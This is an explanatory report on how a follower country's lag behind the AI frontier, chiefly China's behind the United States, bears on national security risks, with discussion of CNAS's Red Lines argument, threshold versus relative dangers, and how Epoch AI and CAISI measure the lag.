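# How much a follower's lag in frontier AI changes national security risk

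## What it means for a country to trail the AI frontier

A country trails the AI frontier when its developers' best models are less capable than the best models in the world. American companies have built the most capable models for years, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Governments treat this gap as a matter of national security. It influences which chips the United States lets other countries buy and how strictly it is willing to regulate its own AI labs.

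In the summer of 2026, three accounts of how far China trails the United States in AI came out within six weeks and seemed to contradict one another. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, and Axios declared in *China just erased America's AI lead* that the commanding American lead was gone. Bloomberg Businessweek later took a similar view in an article that ran in Mexico as El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), reporting that K3 practically matched the best model from the American company Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. But a week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, reported in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 was well below the leading American models at breaking into computer systems. In June the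 Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already argued in *Red Lines* (2026) that the size of the gap was the wrong thing to watch.

The accounts conflict less than they appear to because they rely on different tests. Axios used tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) and a general ranking of written answers, while the two institutes tested attacks. Rankings also become outdated quickly. By mid-September K3 had slipped from third to ninth in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

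The effect of a lag on national security depends partly on what the follower can do despite it. A follower can adapt older models, download open ones, copy or steal better ones, or try another technical route. If it can do serious harm with the abilities the leader had six months ago, a six-month lead delays that harm by six months. How much the delay improves safety depends on what the leader does with the time.

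### Models, weights and compute

Writers use the word *frontier* in two senses. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) adopts the British government's definition of frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Others reserve the word for models that could endanger public safety. The two senses can diverge over time, because a model that led the field in January may be overtaken by December but can still do everything it could do in January. The first sense, which ranks models against each other, is the useful one for comparing countries. The frontier is then the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. The leader is the country whose developers have reached that level, and a follower is a country whose best models fall short of it.

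A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes them as the strength of the connections in a neural network, so they largely determine what the model produces from a given input. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in February 2026, has 744 billion weights, according to CNAS. To train a model, the developer puts an enormous number of examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Running the model means putting requests through the finished weights, at a cost that grows with use.

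Training AI models and serving them to users both take compute, or computing power, which in practice means specialised chips in data centres. With more chips, a company can train a stronger model or serve more users. Once trained, though, a model can be moved to another country. The non-profit 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of American chips. Each of their suitcases held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

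The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access to them, so that customers send in requests and get back answers. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, as Moonshot did with K3 eleven days after the launch. People often call such models "open source", but *open-weight* is more exact, since the developer usually keeps back the training data and code. A company can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but nobody can recall them afterwards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk.

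A poor or heavily sanctioned state may be able to download an AI model for free but still lack the chips to do much with it. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), points out that K3, which is free to download, is too large for a laptop or desktop computer. It needs data-centre chips, and American firms make almost all of those that can run it.

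Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer asks the stronger model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions, records the answers (and the reasoning, where it can see it), and trains its own model to imitate them. American laboratories routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, but their terms of service forbid competitors from doing the same. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that their progress depends on it. Distillation is only one way to benefit from a leader's work, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese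 AI?* proposes the broader term "drafting", after the cyclist who rides in another's slipstream. A laboratory drafting some months behind the leaders can also read what they publish, reuse efficiency gains they have already proven, and buy the same training materials later for less.

### Lag and capability gap

A country's distance behind the AI frontier can be measured as a lag or as a capability gap. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching the same level. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability on the same date. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave both in November 2026. On Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The article separately gave an estimated lag of up to nine months.

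A follower's lag in time and its gap in capability can change independently. Suppose the leader's best model scores 40 in January and 50 in July, and the follower reaches 40 in July. The lag is six months and the gap is 10 points. By the next January, the leader has sped up and scores 70, while the follower scores 50, as the leader did the previous July. The lag is still six months, but the gap has doubled to 20 points.

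Reporting the gap as a percentage adds to the confusion. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Converting that figure into months requires knowing which tests it is based on and how fast American scores on them were rising. Most published estimates of China's lag in 2026 are between three and nine months, and nearly all of them describe general ability.

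A country's lag also differs from one ability to another. K3 beat the top American models in the front-end coding tests that Axios cited. But in the government institutes' simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. McGuire reads the institutes' findings as a lag of about six months in cyber capability. For security purposes, the relevant lag is the one in the particular dangerous ability, and an overall ranking may be a poor guide to it.

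Many people also count things other than model capability as part of "the AI race". Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, lists talent, electricity, data, commercial success, the popularity of open models and the spread of AI through the economy. China, for instance, generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that is not a measure of what Chinese models can do, and Qian argues that it cannot make up for the advanced chips China lacks. Some of these things may matter a good deal for national power, but they are separate from the lag.

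### Which risks, and to whom

National security risk here covers five kinds of danger. The first is cyber attack, which involves finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. The second is military power, where AI is already in use. The American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2026 warned that AI had influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. The third is biological weapons, where the worry is that a model supplies expertise an attacker lacks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, scored 38.6% on a virology test against a human average of 22.6%, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNAS report. Doing well on a test is much easier than building a weapon, but the model is old by the field's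 standards and anyone can download it.

Espionage and repression belong together because the ability to sift intercepted messages, track people and censor what they write serves both. Economic dependence develops more slowly and is harder to see. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, which they run on local servers, and the San Francisco start-up Polsia told Businessweek that moving most of its work to a model from Shanghai's MiniMax had cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000. Nobody forced these firms to use Chinese models, but CNAS fears that widespread adoption gives Beijing leverage and gives its intelligence services more places to look for a way in, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

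Most English-language writing on the subject takes the leader's point of view, asking what China's models mean for the United States. America's allies face many of the same risks. Third countries are in a more awkward position because they may come to depend on either side. CNAS worries about developing countries being locked into Chinese infrastructure. Editors at the Chinese magazine *Wenhua Zongheng*, who introduced the translation of the CNAS report that Huxiu carried, worry about dependence on the United States. They argue that the world relies so heavily on American computing, payment systems, satellite positioning and operating systems that Washington can use them as a weapon. They cite the limits it put on Russia's use of some American software and information services after the war in Ukraine began.

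China, the follower, also sees its lag as a danger to itself. In a 13 September 2026 article, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that makes it easier to find weaknesses in software and turn them into weapons. He warned that certain nations and groups can now "execute complex hacking tasks". From Beijing's perspective, a rival may hold tools that China's own defenders lack throughout a six-month lag. Chinese leaders call for faster development and technological self-reliance, but also say they need to control the risks.

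### Kinds of follower

China has seven developers with formidable systems near the frontier, by CNAS's count: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power, and that the combined earnings of China's six leading AI companies are about a tenth of those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) attribute part of China's progress to domestic chips, talent and data, and part to American sources, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers. The distinction matters because the United States has some hope of cutting off the American sources, but little hope of cutting off the domestic ones.

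Allied states may trail by more than China does and yet pose no threat to the leader. Stanford University's annual AI Index credited Europe with 3 notable models in 2024, against 40 for the United States and 15 for China, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. An ally can usually buy access to the leader's models and sometimes gets more access than a customer would. The joint British and American tests, for example, used closed American models with their safeguards switched off. An ally may also have something the leader needs, as the Netherlands does with ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. The main risks to an ally from its own lag are dependence on the leader and attack by an adversary closer to the frontier.

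Russia, Iran and North Korea rely mostly on models that other countries have built. There is far less public evidence about them than about China, though OpenAI has exposed covert Russian propaganda campaigns that used ChatGPT, as the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal noted in *Насколько Китай отстает от США в искусственном интеллекте*. The lag of such a state's own laboratories hardly matters. A better measure is the best model it can download, rent under a false name or steal, and the chips it has to run that model on. This makes CAISI's practice of distinguishing China's domestic frontier from the global frontier of open-weight models useful. When Moonshot published K3's weights in July, every state with enough suitable hardware gained access to a stronger model that day without having to train one.

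### What the months are supposed to be worth

David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", gave the best-known statement of the view that any lead is precious. The United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", he said in June 2026, "so really, every month counts". Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* describes him arguing against proposals for an AI approval agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. Sacks thought such an agency could make the United States lose the race. The reasoning is that safety review takes time and so shortens the lead.

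A year earlier Sacks had put the American lead at "maybe three to six months", so by his own figures it had grown, yet he treated the matter as no less urgent. 80,000 Hours also objects that while in office he pushed to loosen restrictions on the chipmaker Nvidia's sales abroad, an odd policy for someone worried about a lead of only months. Others can accept his estimate without accepting his conclusion. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, also puts the lead at about six months, but he warned at a Harvard forum in October that staying ahead should not come at the expense of safety, as The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reported.

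CNAS argues that Chinese AI systems should be judged by what they can do, whether or not American systems do it better.

Others compare countries by how much use they can make of their models, rather than by their best model. Lennart Heim, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), expected Chinese models to match American ones and thought the larger American stock of chips mattered more. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology favours the country that spreads it most widely through its economy, which need not be the country that invented it. The two measures can favour different sides. The United States is well ahead on Heim's measure, whereas JPMorganChase says China has bet on adopting AI at scale and building it into physical systems.

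## How a lag enters national security risk

In the simplest model of a lag, the follower repeats the leader's progress exactly, τ (tau) months late. The follower's capability today is what the leader's was τ months ago. No real country follows another this exactly, so the model is only an illustration.

Suppose an AI model needs a certain level of capability to cause a particular kind of harm. If the leader reaches that level in January and the lag is seven months, the follower reaches it in August. A longer lag delays the follower but doesn't stop it from reaching that level. This kind of danger is called threshold risk because it begins once a country has a certain capability, even if another country has more.

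Relative risk depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities at a given moment. If two air forces let software fly their fighters, for example, each cares mainly about whether its software beats the other's. The gap is roughly the leader's rate of progress multiplied by the lag, τ.

### From months to a gap

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of nearly 40 tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones on this scale by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

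A seven-month lag equals about 9 points when the frontier advances 15 points a year, but it equaled less than 5 at the earlier pace. A follower that stayed exactly seven months behind throughout would therefore have seen its gap in points nearly double.

The "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, illustrates the effect. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a leader seven months ahead has a model that can complete tasks twice as long as the follower's can. If it doubles every four months, the leader's tasks can be about 3.4 times as long (2 to the power of 7/4). So when the leader's model can complete 16-hour tasks, the follower's can complete eight-hour tasks in the slower case and tasks of less than five hours in the faster one.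 Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in this measure to October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

The table applies the same arithmetic to the shortest, average and longest Chinese lags in Epoch AI's data.

| Lag | Gap at 8 points a year | Gap at 15 points a year | Ratio of task lengths, doubling every 7 months | Ratio of task lengths, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
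| 4 months | 2.7 points | 5.0 points | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 months | 4.7 points | 8.8 points | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 14 months | 9.3 points | 17.5 points | 4.0 | 11.3 |

Even without any acceleration, a gap can look constant or growing depending on the scale. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons so that progress forms a roughly straight line, and on such a chart a constant lag appears as a constant distance. Measured in hours, the distance doubles every time the horizon does. If the leader can do two-hour tasks and the follower one-hour tasks, then three doublings later they can do 16-hour and eight-hour tasks. The leader's advantage has grown from one hour to eight, although the lag and the ratio are unchanged. The follower can now do a full day's work, which may matter more to its potential victims than the gap on either scale.

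The rule of thumb comes close for Kimi K3, which Epoch AI scores at 157.3. American models had scored 156.2 on 5 February and 158.6 on 5 March, so K3 was about five months behind when it came out on 16 July. The best American model then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, about five points higher. At Epoch AI's growth rate since September 2024, 14 points a year, a five-month lag would produce a gap of about six points. Each score has a margin of error of two or three points either way, so the close match is partly luck.

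If American progress instead fell back to 8 points a year and China stayed seven months behind, the gap would shrink from 9 points to 5. Newspapers would probably report that China was catching up, but it would still reach each new level seven months after the United States.

### Which dangers have a threshold

One way to sort the dangers is by whether a better model in the leader's hands helps the person at risk. It usually doesn't help people under mass surveillance. CNAS describes a leaked dataset from a server linked to the Chinese company Baidu, with prompts that tell a model to sort online content into 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring services". Once a model can sort posts well enough, a person whose post is banned gains nothing from the leader having a better one. Surveillance is therefore mainly a threshold risk, and for much of the work the threshold is low. The Chinese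 surveillance firms SenseTime and iFLYTEK have already improved their products with models as old as DeepSeek-R1.

Help with a pathogen is similar. A model either can or cannot supply the expertise an attacker lacks, and if it can, a better model elsewhere may not do much to remedy the harm. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) suggest in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that even a very capable program for predicting protein structures might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. An autonomous cyber campaign, in which an AI system carries out an attack from start to finish with little human help, also has a threshold, at least while the victims' defences stay the same.

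In air combat, code-breaking contests and AI-aided weapons research, the outcome depends mainly on how a country's AI compares with its opponent's, so a very small gap can bring a very large reward. The software that won last year's dogfights may lose to this year's. A country that uses AI to attack an enemy's codes also has to use it to find the weaknesses in its own, so a month's advantage can decide which side reads the other's messages. A new missile matters to the extent that the other side has not developed a countermeasure. Pilz and colleagues call such situations zero-sum competition and take their examples from civilian life: a slightly faster trader can take a profit before another, and a lawyer's argument only has to be better than the opponent's.

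The sorting is rough, since a relative danger can also have a threshold. For example, two sides cannot fight with AI pilots until AI can fly a fighter. CNAS notes that today's large models use too much energy to run on board most weapons and respond too slowly over a network, so this contest has hardly begun for general-purpose models.

Cyber attack is both a relative and a threshold risk because defenders use AI too. If a follower's model learns to find a certain type of flaw in August, a bank whose security team used a leading model in the spring may already have fixed every such flaw. A hospital that last updated its software two years ago will have fixed none. The bank's risk is relative because it depends on whether the bank stays ahead of the attacker. The hospital faces a threshold risk that began in August, and the American lead doesn't protect it until someone installs the updates.

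### The CNAS argument for absolute risk

*Red Lines*, a June 2026 CNAS report, makes the fullest argument for judging a follower by what its models can do. Its author, Daniel Remler, previously led AI policy in a technology office at the US State Department. He writes only about China, but much of his argument would apply to any hostile follower.

A 2017 Chinese law requires every organisation and citizen to support national intelligence work, and Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse the Communist Party. He accepts that practical obstacles slow military use of civilian technology. Still, if he is right, the army and the security services will eventually have access to a capability that a Chinese start-up develops to sell to programmers.

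Remler then divides the resulting risks into three domains. The kinetic domain is physical force, in which he includes offensive cyber operations and biological weapons. The cognitive domain is what people believe and are able to say, and the economic-technological domain is control over industries, supply chains and markets. In each domain harm can arrive by two routes, which he calls vectors. Either the Party uses AI itself, or Chinese models spread abroad and do damage or create dependence there. Three domains and two vectors give six categories:

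| Domain | The Party uses AI itself | Chinese AI spreads abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic | Military modernisation | Hostile states and groups gain dangerous tools |
| Cognitive | Surveillance, censorship and influence campaigns | Openings for espionage and the spread of the Party's ideas |
| Economic-technological | Industrial dominance | Economic leverage over countries that depend on Chinese AI |

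The next premise is that better Chinese models increase the risk in all six categories, whatever American models can do. Remler makes the point with two charts of American and Chinese models' scores on CyBench, a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. The first, titled "A Widening Cyber Gap", compares each country's best score over time. The second adds approximate thresholds for basic exploitation, attacks with several linked steps, and complex autonomous operations, and Remler uses it to ask whether the real story is one of "Increasingly Dangerous Capabilities". It shows Chinese models getting closer to abilities that could hurt Americans, even though a reader of the first chart might conclude that American policy was working.

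Remler also thinks there is little time left. Chinese models had trailed by roughly 3 to 12 months over the previous two years. The ones he reviewed could handle straightforward security tests but needed human guidance for complex attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 could match a mid-level operator on some tasks without help. He expected Chinese systems to reach that level in 2026.

His last premise, about politics, is that policy built on rankings "breeds complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap narrows". Officials who see a growing lead may assume all is well while China accumulates ways to do harm. If the lead shrinks, they may conclude that China is about to win, even if they don't know what its models can do. He would rather set goals about particular abilities, such as delaying when Chinese AI can sustain certain kinds of autonomous cyber attack.

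The argument is convincing for the threshold risks but weaker as a general rule, because some of Remler's own categories are relative. Industrial dominance means outcompeting other countries' industries, which depends on how good those industries are. Military modernisation matters largely relative to the forces it would face. Even dependence on Chinese AI is partly relative, since a ministry choosing between a Chinese and an American model will compare their quality and price. Remler concedes part of this when he writes that a wider American lead would reduce some risks in some categories, though it would eliminate none.

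His goal of delay also involves the lag. If the United States already has an ability, delaying China's arrival at it by a year lengthens the lag for that ability by a year. The absolute approach therefore still requires measuring lags, but it uses the lag for each dangerous ability and has little use for an overall ranking.

Remler's claim about complacency and defeatism is plausible, but Remler only explains how officials could misread a lead and doesn't name a decision that went wrong because they did. The public record is mixed. A growing lead did not make David Sacks complacent, but Axios's announcement that the lead was gone is closer to what Remler fears. Thresholds could cause the same problem. A government that has set one may relax while a rival's models are just below it and panic when they cross it.

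### Finding the line

To act on thresholds, a government has to know where they are, which is hard because they usually aren't sharp lines. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, which researchers can score directly, from its capabilities, the real-world problems it can solve. Performance tends to improve continuously. Capabilities can appear more abruptly, but even then the change is usually fast rather than instant, as when language models went from producing broken sentences to producing usable text.

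K3 illustrates the difficulty. It got only about halfway through the British and American institutes' simulated attack, but a skilled criminal might still find that much automation useful. Remler himself says that AI help with any link in the chain makes the whole attack cheaper. If so, some of the danger arrives well before the threshold for full autonomy and grows gradually.

Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. CNAS warns that models do better on the same CyBench puzzles when testers give them more capable supporting software, which is why GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each appear twice on its second chart. A follower's model could therefore score below a threshold in one laboratory and above it in another. CNAS admits that today's tests do not yet fully support the approach it recommends, and several of its proposals are for more testing, including a classified programme at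 the Department of Energy's laboratories.

A bigger problem is that the harm a capability can do changes over time. Remler writes that a Chinese system able to run an autonomous cyber campaign threatens American security whether or not an American system is better. That is true if nobody has used the American system for defence. But if the United States had reached the same level a year earlier and spent that year finding and fixing flaws in its power grid, the Chinese system would have fewer flaws to exploit. How many fewer depends on how long the repairs take compared with the lag.

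So τ can matter even for threshold risks, because in the simple model it sets the date on which the follower becomes dangerous, and therefore which defences are in place by then. The delay is of little value if defenders have nothing useful to do with the time or do not use it. It could even make things worse if the country connects more of its hospitals and factories to vulnerable software in the meantime.

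### How dangerous abilities spread

So far, the lag has been an input to the model. Pilz and colleagues offer one explanation for why a follower catches up and why the leader may stay ahead regardless. Chips deliver more computation per dollar each year, and better methods need less computation to reach the same result. Pilz and colleagues combine these two trends into "compute efficiency", the performance a developer gets for a given investment in training. They write this as p = f(i), where i is the investment in dollars and p is the resulting model's performance. The function f rises over time, so the same money buys a better model next year than it does today.

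A rise in f has two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed investment buys better performance, which also helps the richest developers. They use each improvement to move further ahead while others reach the level they have just passed.

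Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three developers and a dangerous "Capability X". The largest investor reaches X first. After further gains in efficiency, a company with a moderate budget can train a model with X, and later a single person can. By then the largest investor has moved well beyond X and may have found another dangerous capability, Y. Both sides of the policy debate can use this example. CNAS is mainly worried about the access effect, which eventually brings X to everyone. Those who want to protect the American lead rely on the performance effect, because it gives the leader a stronger model to defend with when a weaker actor gets X.

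The cost figures allow a rough estimate of the lag a smaller budget should produce. A fall from $1,000 to $5 in four years means the cost halved about every six months. At that rate, and with constant budgets, a follower with half the leader's money would reach each level about six months late, and one with a sixteenth would be about two years late. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about a sixteenth of the computation used for OpenAI's GPT-5. Yet K2 Thinking scored at a level that an American model had passed less than seven months earlier.

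The comparison is crude, because costs for language models may fall faster than they did for image classifiers, and Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. A follower can also rent, download or steal a stronger model, and so gain a capability long before it could afford to train a model that has it. The basic version of Pilz and colleagues' model excludes these routes by assuming that developers can use only what they train themselves.

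Two other trends help the leader. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest developers have increased their budgets much faster than everyone else. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leading companies have also become more secretive about their methods, which makes it harder for others to make the same efficiency gains. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4.

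In some fields the leader eventually runs out of room to improve, which Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Programs could already identify handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so two decades of further progress have made little difference for reading postcodes. Their other example is face recognition, where error rates are as low as one in a thousand. A police force that wants to pick people out of a crowd may lose very little by trailing the frontier by a year or two. Near a ceiling, the leader's remaining advantage may be that it can run more copies of an equally good model.

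The leader's stronger models offer the least protection against a follower like China. Pilz and colleagues expect defenders' models to exceed attackers' models by the most when the attacker is an individual with little computing power, and by much less when the attacker is an authoritarian state that can train models near the frontier. If that state's developers publish their models' weights, the individual may get a near-frontier model too.

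Better models also improve defense only if people put them to use. Pilz and colleagues note that companies may not build defensive tools unless governments pay for them, and that an AI system guarding a sensitive network might need permission to act there without waiting for a human. A dangerous ability can also go unnoticed until a model is in wide use. If the leader's model gains such an ability in January, the leader notices it in May, and the follower's model gains it in August, defenders have only three months of the seven-month lag to prepare.

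## How the lag is measured

Researchers estimate a lag from test scores and release dates because they cannot observe it directly. They combine many tests into one scale, plot the leader's best score over time, and count the months since the leader first reached the follower's present score. Each step leaves room for judgement, and estimates of China's lag in 2026 ranged from under two months to a year.

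### From scores to months

A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is useful for only a short time. Once the leading models solve nearly all of it, it no longer distinguishes them, and researchers replace it with a harder one. To compare models across years, they need a scale that accounts for how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI's index does this by estimating each model's ability together with each benchmark's difficulty and how steeply its scores rise as models improve. The analyst scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models therefore don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks.

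Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the predecessor of K3, illustrates the remaining steps. Epoch AI gives K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November. American developers therefore passed K2.6's level between those two releases, so K2.6 was five to eight and a half months behind.

The range is wide because records advance in jumps. Counting from the first American model that beat the follower gives a short lag, and counting from an earlier one that fell just short gives a long lag. For Kimi K3, the analyst scaling01 put these two figures at 4.4 and 5.3 months. scaling01 also fitted a trend line to each country's record and found a gap of 6.1 months between the lines. Trend lines smooth out the jumps, but they can hide a real change of pace. If K3 marked the start of a Chinese acceleration, the Chinese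 line would barely move until more models kept up the faster pace.

The scores are uncertain too. When Epoch AI updated its table, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose by 1.9 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 1.7, but Gemini 3 Pro fell by half a point. DeepSeek's score hardly changed relative to GPT-5.2 but rose by 2.4 points relative to Gemini 3 Pro, or about two months of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year.

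The lag also depends on when it is measured. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a better model, then grows by a month every month until the next one. By the shorter count, K2.6 was five months behind at its launch, and China would have been seven months behind by late June if no better Chinese model had appeared. Many estimates come out just after a Chinese release, when the lag is near its lowest.

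All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. An official preparing for a new danger needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. scaling01 estimated that, if past trends continued, Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026. The 90% range was about nine to 14 months. The 11-month estimate is almost twice the backward-looking lag for K3, though it depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview as well as on the trend.

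Epoch AI's figures show a similar difference. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap takes almost seven months to close. The backward-looking lag of four months is shorter partly because it ignores how far the first closed model to pass a given open one is ahead of it, which may be several points.

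### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a simpler version of the same statistics. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had examined by then, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. Its method comes from Item Response Theory, which researchers developed for grading exams. The theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from a record of which students answered which questions correctly. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

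In the one-parameter form that CAISI uses, the chance that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), work out as e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the comparison, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities.

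CAISI reports ability on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, and this 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds (10 to the power of 460/400). On a task that V4 solves half the time, V4's odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, which is a 93% chance. GPT-5.5 would solve about 61% of tasks that V4 solves 10% of the time, and about 99% of those that V4 solves 90% of the time.

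CAISI fitted the model to 35 AI systems and 16 benchmarks. V4 took nine of these, in five domains:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 5 |
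| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% | 3 |

Two of the benchmarks use tasks that CAISI or its partners keep private, so developers should not have been able to train on them. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles. Its "semi-private" tasks may have reached a few outside companies during testing.

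Overall, V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI's trend lines for the two countries are also roughly eight months apart. V4's rating has a statistical error of 28 points either way. The American record rose by roughly 54 points a month in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so this error amounts to about two weeks. The choice of tests affects the measured lag much more than the statistical error does.

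### Two months on DeepSeek's tests

V4 looks much closer to the frontier in DeepSeek's technical report than in CAISI's tests. According to CAISI, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, and those models were only about two months old. In CAISI's own tests, Opus 4.6 scored 999, 199 points above V4, which means its odds of solving a given task are about three times V4's.

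CAISI inferred the two-month lag from DeepSeek's benchmarks, but DeepSeek itself gave a longer estimate. Its report says V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months", as Chris McGuire notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

A developer that picks its own benchmarks can leave out those where its model does badly, and DeepSeek's report did not include PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond or the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Scores on public tests may also be too high because developers can train on similar questions. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to the Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese laboratories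 may be teaching to the test, possibly without meaning to.

Secrecy may not fully explain the larger lag on private tests, since those tests often contain unusual tasks as well. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, was about seven months behind on WeirdML, a private test of odd machine-learning problems, and a year behind on SimpleBench, which uses trick questions to test common sense. Zhipu could have avoided training on any public test and still built a model that was weak on trick questions. But GLM-5.2 also beat GPT-5.5 on an exam of office work that Artificial Analysis published six days after GLM-5.2's release. Zhipu could not have trained the model for that exam, so new or secret tests don't always show a large American lead.

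### The case against CAISI's figure

Outsiders cannot check some of the most important results. PortBench is private, and when CAISI released the V4 evaluation, it had not yet published a full description of the benchmark or a detailed account of its statistical method. Publishing the tasks would let others verify the scores, but developers could then train on the tasks, which would make the scores less meaningful. Independent auditors could examine the tasks without publishing them, which would solve much of this problem.

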